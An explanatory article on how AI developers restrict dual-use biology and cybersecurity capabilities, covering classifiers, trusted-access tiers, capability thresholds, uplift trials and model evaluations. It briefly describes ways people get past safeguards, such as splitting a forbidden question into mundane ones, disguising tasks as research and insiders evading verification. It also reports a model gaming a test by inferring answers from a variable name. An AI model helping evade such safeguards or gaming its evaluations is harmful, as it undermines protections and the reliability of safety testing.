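# Restricting dangerous AI capabilities in biology and cybersecurity, and deciding who gets access

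## Dual-use capability and the points at which it can be restricted

An AI model has a dual-use capability when the same outputs, or nearly the same, can serve both legitimate work and serious harm. Export law has long used the term "dual-use" for goods with both civilian and military uses. AI developers apply it mainly to biology, where a model that helps design a medicine might also help someone make a weapon, and to cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws for people who will fix them can find the same flaws for attackers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, block many requests in these fields by default but lift some of the blocks for users whose identity and work they have checked.

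### The same request from two people

In cybersecurity, a vulnerability is a flaw in software that an outsider can abuse, and an exploit is a working method of abusing it. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their systems and report how they did it. A tester often needs an exploit to prove that a flaw is real and worth fixing. A criminal trying to steal the same company's customer records needs the same exploit and could ask for it in the same words. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of the request "find vulnerabilities in my code", which may come from someone about to patch a program or from someone about to attack it, and the wording doesn't establish whose code it is.

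A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists. Anthropic uses the term N-day for a flaw that is already public but still unpatched on some devices, and attributes a large fraction of real-world harm to N-days. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that the company's security model GPT-5.6-Cyber found two unknown flaws in V8, the component of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and that an attacker could have combined them. OpenAI's researchers confirmed the findings and passed them to Google, which issued a fix. The work before disclosure would have looked much the same if the finder had meant to sell the flaws.

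Developers can also allow users to look for vulnerabilities but not to develop exploits for them. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, this rule applies to users of Fable 5.1, a public Claude model.

In biology, a vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker may ask about the same virus. The researcher may want to know which features of its surface proteins human antibodies recognise, since a vaccine has to prepare the body to recognise them. The attacker could use the same answer. Their laboratory work often overlaps too. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) points out that makers of live vaccines must grow the pathogen they want to protect people against, and that the blood-pressure drug captopril began with toxic components that scientists isolated from snake venom.

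A software exploit works as soon as someone runs it against the right target, whereas a biological design has no effect until someone makes the molecule and gets it to function. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) concludes from controlled laboratory studies that hands-on skill remains a substantial barrier. That barrier has to be weighed against the scale of the possible harm. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and that cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have lowered some of the material obstacles.

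A general-purpose language model such as Claude or GPT answers in prose and code, while a biological design tool is a specialised model, trained on biological data, that predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological parts. For example, AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, and Evo 2, trained on about nine trillion DNA base pairs, generates new DNA in stretches of a million base pairs or more. People typically give such a tool a sequence or a structure without saying why they want the result, so the developer has even less information for guessing their purpose.

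Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, describes the difficulty these pairs create. Many requests are clearly harmless and some are clearly harmful, but others fall in a grey zone where the harm depends on who is asking and why. A developer who refuses every grey-zone request turns away legitimate users, which is over-refusal, while one who answers them all will sometimes help an attacker, which Wybitul calls under-refusal. Attackers can exploit this leniency by breaking a forbidden question into several mundane ones.

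If the tester and the criminal send identical words, any rule that depends on the words alone must treat them alike, and it will be wrong about one of them. Real conversations contain further clues, such as earlier questions, uploaded files or the name of an employer. But the user supplies all of these, and Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so such clues will mostly catch careless users. Wybitul therefore proposes releasing grey-zone answers only to users with verified credentials.

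Few queries fall in the grey zone. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that a rule covering every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries. But pathogen-related questions may take up most of a virologist's working day.

### Hosted models and open weights

How much a developer can do about the dilemma depends on where the model runs. A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, that training adjusts and that determine the model's answers. With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on computers that it or a cloud partner controls. Users send requests over the internet, and the developer can screen, block or record each request, or close the user's account.

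The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights for anyone to download and cannot recall the copies. Users can run the model on private hardware without the developer's filters, and can train it further to change what it will do.

Stealing a model's weights removes the safeguards just as publishing them does, so Anthropic paired the new filters it introduced in May 2025 with more than 100 security controls around its weights. One control limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights. Because the weights are a very large file, this limit gives the company time to notice a theft and stop it.

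Many biological design tools are at least partly open-source. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools from 76 countries, which examined 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those 57, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of the tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source. In cybersecurity, OpenAI predicted in February 2026 that many capable models, some with open weights, would soon be widely available. A developer's restrictions on a hosted model apply only to that model, so their value depends partly on what an attacker can get elsewhere.

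### Five points of restriction

The earliest way to restrict a dangerous capability is to leave hazardous material out of the training data. More than 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on sensitive biological data used for training, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). The makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses known to infect humans. Chan and colleagues report that other researchers later trained the model further on data from 110 such viruses, which gave it a modest ability in the excluded area. A developer can also try to remove knowledge after training, a technique called unlearning, though Wybitul notes that many of these methods hide the knowledge without erasing it. A developer choosing training data can filter by subject but not by who will use the model, so vaccine researchers lose the same capabilities as attackers.

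Developers next train the model to decline certain requests. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to refuse clearly malicious ones, such as a request for help stealing credentials. A trained refusal can depend on everything in the conversation, including the user's stated job and purpose, but the model cannot check whether any of it is true. The refusal behaviour is part of the weights, so copies of an open-weight model keep some protection until a user trains it away.

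Classifiers are separate, usually smaller models that read requests or answers and flag or block those in a forbidden category. The system may stop a flagged request or pass it to a less capable model, called a fallback. For example, when a classifier flags a biology request to Fable 5, a public Claude model from Anthropic, Opus 5 answers instead because it has less biological ability. Like the main model, a classifier works from the text and has no independent information about the person who wrote it. Classifiers are practical because developers can adjust them. Anthropic rewrote the rules for Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it within several weeks. A developer can also switch a classifier off for chosen accounts while leaving it on for everyone else.

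OpenAI's tests show that a model's refusals and the classifiers around it are separate barriers. The tests used advanced security requests, such as those for chains of exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with all safeguards in place and 2.0% for vetted users who had the classifiers removed, because the model's own refusals still blocked nearly everything. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI trained to refuse fewer such requests, completed 95.0%. The tests cover only the most sensitive work, so the classifiers may matter more for other requests, and OpenAI acknowledges that they also block legitimate defence.

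The user's account is the first point at which the developer can use information from outside the conversation. Under Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, an individual must have a government photo ID ready and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants must describe their security work, and those who want the riskiest capabilities must provide further proof. Schemes of this kind can be called "trusted access". An access tier is one level within a scheme, with its own entry conditions and its own set of relaxed safeguards.

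From account checks, a developer can learn who someone is and what that person has done before, but not what the person intends or what happens to an answer once it leaves the developer's systems. Chan and colleagues treat insiders as a distinct risk because people with real credentials can get past verification and monitoring.

The decision to release a model is the broadest control. A developer can keep a model back, give it to a few organisations, or sell it to everyone, and it must choose using test results, without a record of how the public will use the model. Companies usually tie the decision to a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability, set in advance, at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI delayed its Astra model in August 2026 after the model reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted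 new model* (2026). Anthropic limits its Mythos line by customer and offers *Claude Mythos 5.2* only to organisations that pass its verification. For an open-weight model, release is the last of these decisions the developer can make.

A developer can to some extent substitute one control for another. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that the classifier would stop many harmless questions. The company said the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the safeguards. Blocking biology queries let people in other fields use the model sooner, though it mostly disadvantaged biologists.

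### From May 2025 to autumn 2026

- **May 2025.** Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which added real-time classifiers against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company had not yet established that the model required them. Anthropic already allowed some users to have models without these classifiers.
- **5 February 2026.** OpenAI began a pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber, which links security capabilities to identity checks.
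- **April 2026.** Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, as the company recalls in Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). OpenAI added tiers to its own programme and reserved a permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, for the highest.
- **16 April 2026.** OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, and offered it only to qualified customers through trusted access.
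- **June 2026.** Anthropic released one model in two forms, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities*: Fable 5, with guardrails on cybersecurity and biology, and a new version of Mythos without some of them.
- **10 August 2026.** OpenAI opened two tiers for approved defenders. Daybreak Blue offers general models with relaxed safeguards, and Daybreak Red offers specialised security models.
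- **6 October 2026.** Anthropic replaced the single level of its Cyber Verification Program with three: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense Access.

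## When a capability is judged dangerous enough to restrict

Developers apply these controls when they judge that a model's help would make a real difference to an attacker. They call that difference uplift, meaning how much more likely a person is to succeed, or how much faster, with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. If 20 in 100 novices complete a laboratory task with only the internet, and 30 in 100 complete it with a model as well, the uplift is ten percentage points, or a risk ratio of 1.5 (the success rate with the model divided by the rate without it). Ratios can mislead when success is rare. Raising the success rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000 gives a risk ratio of 2, though only one more person in 10,000 succeeds.

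A test score measures how often a model answers a tester's questions correctly. A correct answer helps a person only if they could not already find it online, know what to ask, notice when the model is wrong, and can carry out the advice. A model can therefore do very well on a virology test and still make little difference in a laboratory. A model that does poorly on expert questions can also help a beginner a good deal by explaining basics that no expert would think to test.

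### Compared with what, and for whom

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) measures biological uplift to a "novice", defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, against a baseline of unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, before chatbots came into general use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives an undergraduate science or engineering degree as an example of such a background. For its higher threshold, which concerns expert teams, Anthropic's baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

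A fixed baseline keeps gradual increases from going unnoticed. If a developer compared each model only with the one before it, several small gains in a row might each look harmless. But a fixed baseline also counts help that an attacker can now get elsewhere, such as from an open-weight model.

OpenAI calls this second problem "marginal risk". If a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

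### The thresholds

OpenAI's thresholds cover only severe harm, by which it means that thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or that economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. A model reaches the High threshold when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to such harm, and the Critical threshold when it opens a new kind of route. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework was still the foundation of its approach. Anthropic sets two levels for chemical and biological weapons, often called CB-1 and CB-2.

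| Threshold | What the model can do | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats | Protect the weights to a High standard; have High-standard safeguards against misuse before release |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, when connected to laboratory equipment, make a regulated or new threat without human intervention | Halt further development until the company has specified safeguards and security controls for this level |
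| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale operations, by automating entire attacks on reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities | As for High in biology, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Develop working zero-day exploits of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | As for Critical in biology |
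| Anthropic, known weapons (CB-1) | Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain, and deploy, weapons with serious potential for catastrophe | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections, including classifiers, exemptions for trusted users and security for the weights |
| Anthropic, new weapons (CB-2) | Replace the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to design and deploy a new weapon, with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | Extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; identify the most worrying routes and advise policymakers on them |

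The two companies also differ in the evidence they call for. OpenAI starts with automated tests and sets an "indicative threshold" for each in advance, a score at which the model may have reached the dangerous level. Testers should use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. A score above the threshold is not conclusive, and the company can follow up with expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside evaluations. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

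Anthropic considers it too early to specify which evaluations would show that a model had crossed one of its chemical or biological thresholds. Its policy instead recommends that developers across the industry make a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, though Anthropic says it cannot commit to following this recommendation alone. An argument can include evidence that a fixed test would miss, but outsiders have no agreed score to check the conclusion against.

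Anthropic also reworded CB-2 in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* reports that the company considers the change a clarification. According to *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on the company's tests of Mythos Preview, the threshold previously covered any model that could "significantly help" moderately resourced teams with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. The new wording covers less destructive weapons, since consequences comparable to COVID-19 now suffice. But a model must now substitute for a leading specialist, so one that significantly helps a team without replacing its missing expert might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

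### Restricting when a threshold cannot be ruled out

Anthropic and OpenAI have both restricted models before establishing that they were dangerous. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop weapons. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out the Critical level of cybersecurity capability for Astra, and it tightened its security before finishing its assessment.

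A developer might act this early because even a small chance of a large harm can outweigh the loss to legitimate users. Let *p* be the probability that a model has the dangerous ability, *H* the expected harm from releasing it unrestricted if it does, and *L* the loss to legitimate users from restricting it. If restriction prevented all of the harm, it would be worthwhile whenever *pH* > *L*, or *p* > *L*/*H*. If the harm were 100 times the loss, any probability above 1% would be enough, or above 2% if safeguards prevented only half the harm. Nobody has firm values for these quantities, however, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own staff debate how large the biological risk is and whether anyone can meaningfully estimate it.

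The precautionary rule shifts the burden of proof to those who want restrictions lifted, who have to show that the model does not provide meaningful uplift. An inconclusive trial therefore leaves the restrictions in place, whereas it would leave the model open to everyone if developers restricted only proven dangers. A virologist who loses access can hardly meet this burden, because the developer holds the unrestricted model and most of the test results.

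The burden also grows as models improve. Once a model answers nearly every question in a test correctly, the test can no longer help rule out a dangerous capability, and the model's successors will normally inherit the restriction. Anthropic has already had this difficulty with another threshold, the one for automated AI research. It wrote in February 2026 that ruling out that a model had reached this threshold was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

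### Trials with novices

The most direct way to measure uplift is to give some people a model, give others only the internet, and compare how they do. Anthropic ran several such trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Participants with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similar experiment by other researchers in 2023 found no significant difference, which Anthropic attributes to the weaker models of the time. Both experiments assessed written plans and did not test whether participants could carry them out.

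Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested a wider range of computer-based work, using eight sets of biology problems. The researchers were mostly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio. Ten participants without science backgrounds alternated between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, each worked either with or without them, usually on a single coding task. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, though only 11% of participants used Opus 4. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

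Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks with an expert comparison, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not consult colleagues. The sample was small and everyone knew which condition they were in. Even so, the lower end of the interval is well above 1, and the result is good evidence that models from 2025 helped novices with written and computational biology.

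The best evidence from a physical laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience, and randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models. Between June and August 2025, they could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked without human guidance on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, the tasks modelled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

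The model group could use the leading systems from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety classifiers. These included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3 from the start, plus GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 during the last weeks. Staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

Before the trial, the researchers chose completion of all three central tasks (cells, DNA and virus) as their main measure. Four of the 77 participants with models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The clearest sign that models helped was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. That difference just missed statistical significance, but it was significant among participants who attended nearly all the sessions (79.7% with models and 62.5% without).

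Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after the trial. The estimated risk ratio for a typical task was 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio exceeds 1. They then divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

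The trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but not against a doubling of success. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Only nine participants succeeded, which is too few for the main result to prove that the models are safe.

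Cases of suspected misuse cannot fill this gap, because they have no comparison group. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that Anthropic disrupted five potential cases of work that could support biological weapons between December 2025 and August 2026. Two involved research on making dangerous viruses more potent. Anthropic took the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern get around its access controls, but did not conclude that Claude's help had made an attack imminent.

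### Why written tests and laboratory results differ

Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold gain and Hong and colleagues at most a modest one, although the two groups of participants used many of the same models. One reason is that a computer-based test requires only a written answer, while laboratory work also requires keeping cells free of contamination and judging by eye whether they look healthy. Participants in both arms of the laboratory trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

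The models also helped least where novices most needed help. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture without a model, but few people in either group finished the DNA and virus tasks. For DNA assembly, models often produced incorrect sequences or recommended the wrong reagents. Participants with models ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Because the main measure required success at all three tasks, better results in cell culture alone could do little to raise it.

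Novices may also get less help from a model than it could provide. Experts write most benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter or may accept a wrong answer. In the computer-based study, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In the laboratory, 40% of the model group never uploaded a photograph of their work. But participants who used models more heavily did no better at cell culture, so asking more questions is unlikely to close the gap.

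Some of the laboratory results are less reassuring. Of the untrained people who had only the internet to guide them, 55.3% managed cell culture, which suggests that the need for hands-on skill is not a firm barrier. In a 2024 Anthropic pilot with eight people and fairly basic procedures, both groups also did surprisingly well, though the pilot found no uplift. However, Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials and set the stages as separate tasks, so no participant had to do everything an attacker would. The trial also provides little evidence about today's models, which are more than a year newer than those tested.

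### Expert tests and the higher biological levels

Laboratory trials take months, so companies rely on written tests for most release decisions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists four laboratory troubleshooting tests relevant to the High level. OpenAI based each threshold on the performance of human experts. Because the model refuses some dangerous questions, the company also calculated a score that counts refusals as correct answers.

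| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI treated it as High as a precaution, but said laboratory studies might change that conclusion. The third result depends entirely on how one counts refusals. Counting them as correct helps avoid underestimating a model, but it gives an upper bound because the model might have got some of those questions wrong. OpenAI also suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed are close to saturation and may retire them.

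SecureBio wrote the virology questions in the first row. Each presents a laboratory problem with four to ten statements, and a response earns credit only if it selects all the true statements and no false ones. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that this newer model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, against 21.6% for experts. SecureBio excludes refused questions instead of counting them as correct, so its figures are not directly comparable with OpenAI's. The model's lead over experts is so large that this scoring choice hardly affects the comparison between them. The newer model did slightly worse than earlier ones on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge, and SecureBio saw no distinct step change in biological ability.

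To decide whether Astra had reached the Critical level in biology, OpenAI used four tests of biological prediction, such as how well altered virus shells would package DNA and how mutations would change a human protein. Astra scored below the threshold on all four. It scored 0.528 on the virus-shell test, not far below the threshold of 0.600, and 0.40 on the protein test, against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI concluded that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology. It calls the thresholds preliminary and based them partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

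OpenAI has not reported its earlier thresholds consistently. Its *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in June, gave 50% as the level of concern for a test of whether proteins bind to a target. Three months later, the Astra card gave 30% as the past threshold for the same test. The figure for a DNA-design test rose from 80% to 90%. Astra scored 0% and 11.3% on the two tests, so neither change affected its result. OpenAI retired the binding test after finding that some versions of the model had inferred from a variable's name that each question had only one correct answer.

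Anthropic relies more on expert judgement at this level. According to *CB Threat Models*, the company thought Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. The model tended to over-complicate experiments and could not reliably tell workable plans from unworkable ones. In a trial with PhD-level biologists who had no weapons expertise, no participant produced a plan that graders considered both credible and highly dependent on the model's help.

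Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for the later Mythos 5.1. Outside reviewers of the published evidence agreed that the model was unlikely to have crossed the threshold but criticised how Anthropic had established this. Much of the evidence came from fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and Anthropic had added no automated test for CB-2 since May 2026. The reviewers also doubted that a test of RNA sequence design had shown the model's full ability. The model was limited to one million tokens, and they estimated that the people it was compared with had two to ten times its resources.

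The reviewers objected most strongly to the lack of outside testing. Anthropic had given independent evaluators a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to assess other risks, such as the model acting on its own, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic aims to have independent parties review its periodic risk reports. The reviewers also want an independent review for each major model release, and suggested that an outside assessor could at least examine the unpublished data.

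These criticisms are fair, and they matter more when testers conclude that a model is below a threshold than when they conclude it is above. A tester who gives a model too little time may miss an ability but will rarely find one that isn't there. OpenAI acknowledges this about its own evaluations, describing their results as a lower bound on what a model can do. Yet both companies have ruled out the higher biological level because a model failed a limited set of tests, while treating uncertainty about the lower level as a reason to restrict.

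### Why OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity

Cyber evidence involves less guesswork about what happens outside the test, because a tester can watch a software exploit succeed on a real target. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the Critical level.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit 41 known flaws in the browser component V8. OpenAI doubted the result because Astra might have learned about the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

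OpenAI's security experts then had Astra attack widely used, hardened software, including a browser and the core of an operating system. The experts supervised for safety but gave no hints. Astra could use up to 64 subordinate agents and ordinary research tools. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts discovered that this build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. It also found, within 12 hours, a way to gain full control of the operating system from an ordinary user's account.

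Irregular, an outside security lab, tested Astra's ability to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and its successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. But it solved none of the seven hardest challenges, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The Critical definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems. OpenAI's own experiments show that Astra could break into at least two without human direction, and Irregular's results make it less certain how far this ability extends. The rating is a reasonable judgement from strong evidence, but the published results alone do not show that Astra can exploit "many" such systems. If the rating is wrong, it is probably too cautious.

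In practice, OpenAI applied the framework's instruction to halt development narrowly. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements, and added monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. By OpenAI's account, it held back some larger training runs for future versions while smaller-scale work continued, and restarted a major run on 28 August. It released Astra on 3 September, with tighter limits on who could use its most advanced cyber abilities. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that OpenAI acknowledged these limits would also stop some legitimate defensive work. The framework calls for a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI both imposes the halt and decides when to end it.

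## The argument for restriction and the head start for defenders

A model can have a dangerous capability without its developer being justified in withholding it. The case for restriction depends on five premises:

1. The capability gives attackers real uplift.
2. The harm they could do with it is grave.
3. Attackers have no close substitute for the model.
4. Restriction prevents more harm than it costs legitimate users.
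5. No milder measure would work well enough.

A developer needs all five to be true, and some can become false. A restriction may stop making sense within months if a rival releases an equally capable model or engineers build a more precise filter.

### Uplift and the charge of marketing

The evidence for uplift comes largely from tests, and a test can be easier than a real attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, runs "cyber ranges", simulated networks on which a model must complete the many steps of an attack. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these attacks, after Mythos Preview, but the network had no active defences, such as the staff and software a real company would have looking for intruders. Attackers also seem to have made little use of the flaws that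 Anthropic's models have found. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) attributes 442 published flaws to Anthropic. VulnCheck, a security company, knew of only two that attackers had exploited.

That count is weak evidence, because defenders heard about these flaws first and Anthropic keeps the details of most of its findings confidential. It can't show what attackers would have done with the model. Results on real software are more informative. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD could have crashed it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux,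 it combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's account into full control of the machine. Maintainers have since patched all of these flaws. Together with OpenAI's later experiments on Astra, these results make uplift in cybersecurity hard to deny.

The premise has weaker support in biology. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models outperform PhD-level experts at laboratory troubleshooting, but the one large trial in a physical laboratory found no clear gain for novices.

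Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises it. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally made public a draft blog post describing Mythos as "far ahead" of all other models in cyber capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in seven security companies then fell 5% to 11%. When Anthropic announced the model in April, it offered so little evidence that Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, wondered whether the project was mostly a marketing campaign.

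Others might suspect that the company was short of computing power. Large models are expensive to run, and Anthropic set a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for use of Mythos Preview beyond the free credits (a token is a fragment of a word). A developer that cannot serve everyone has a reason to limit access and say it is doing so out of caution.

The model could be dangerous even if Anthropic had either motive. Outside testers can check the danger without knowing anyone's motives, and AISI's results broadly support what Anthropic said about Mythos Preview. Anthropic put the next version on general sale in June as Fable 5, with dual-use security work blocked. That would have been an odd choice if a shortage of computing power were the main obstacle, although the company might have had less capacity in April. Suspicion about motives matters more where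 a developer keeps the evidence to itself, as Anthropic largely does with its tests for biological weapons.

### The size of the harm and the attacker's alternatives

Anthropic estimates that cybercrime costs perhaps $500 billion a year worldwide, but that figure covers all cybercrime, most of which needs no advanced model. Victims can also recover from many attacks by restoring backups or reversing payments. A critic could therefore accept that some attacks are catastrophic and still object to a rule that blocks exploit development in general.

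The best reply is that thousands of products share the same software components, so one flaw can expose all their users. Mythos Preview found such a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library on billions of devices. An attacker could have used it to forge the certificates that browsers use to recognise genuine websites, and then to impersonate a bank. This reply supports restrictions on attacks against widely shared software, but gives much less support to blocking a tester who wants to prove that one company's website is insecure. In biology, few people dispute how serious an engineered epidemic would be, and they mostly disagree about how likely one is.

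Evidence against the premise about substitutes soon appeared. On 30 April, 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Willison's *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities* (2026) pointed out that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable and that OpenAI had already made it generally available. AISI's suite contains 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% on the expert tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%. Opus 4.7, Anthropic's best public model at the time, averaged 48.6%. Schneier's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) added that a smaller and cheaper model could do just as well, though it needed more guidance and supporting software from the user.

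However, GPT-5.5 ran on OpenAI's computers, behind OpenAI's filters and account checks, so an attacker whom Anthropic turned away would still have had to get past those. The smaller model mainly helps attackers who know how to direct it, and they need the least help. Also, if each developer drops its restrictions because the other's model is just as good, both models end up unrestricted, even if neither company wanted that.

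These replies fail once someone publishes the weights of a comparable model, because restrictions on hosted models then mostly affect people who follow the rules.

### What restriction costs, and milder measures

Anthropic estimated in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026) that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. It had admitted about 200 organisations. The rest could face attackers who had obtained similar abilities by stealing a model or building their own. Security researchers call it an "offensive overhang" when attackers have a new capability and most defenders have had no chance to prepare for it.

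A developer can reply that defenders outside the programme still benefit when those inside it fix shared software. Defenders outside it can also use public models, which already find many flaws. Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes.

But if public models are good enough for excluded defenders, they are good enough for many attackers too, so restricting the better model prevents less harm. The reply works only if the restricted model's advantage is more useful for attack than for defence. Anthropic offers some support for this. It believes public models can find many flaws but are less able than Mythos Preview to find the most sophisticated ones or to exploit them. Most defenders need to find and fix flaws more often than they need a working attack.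 Penetration testers are the obvious exception, and they lose a lot from restriction.

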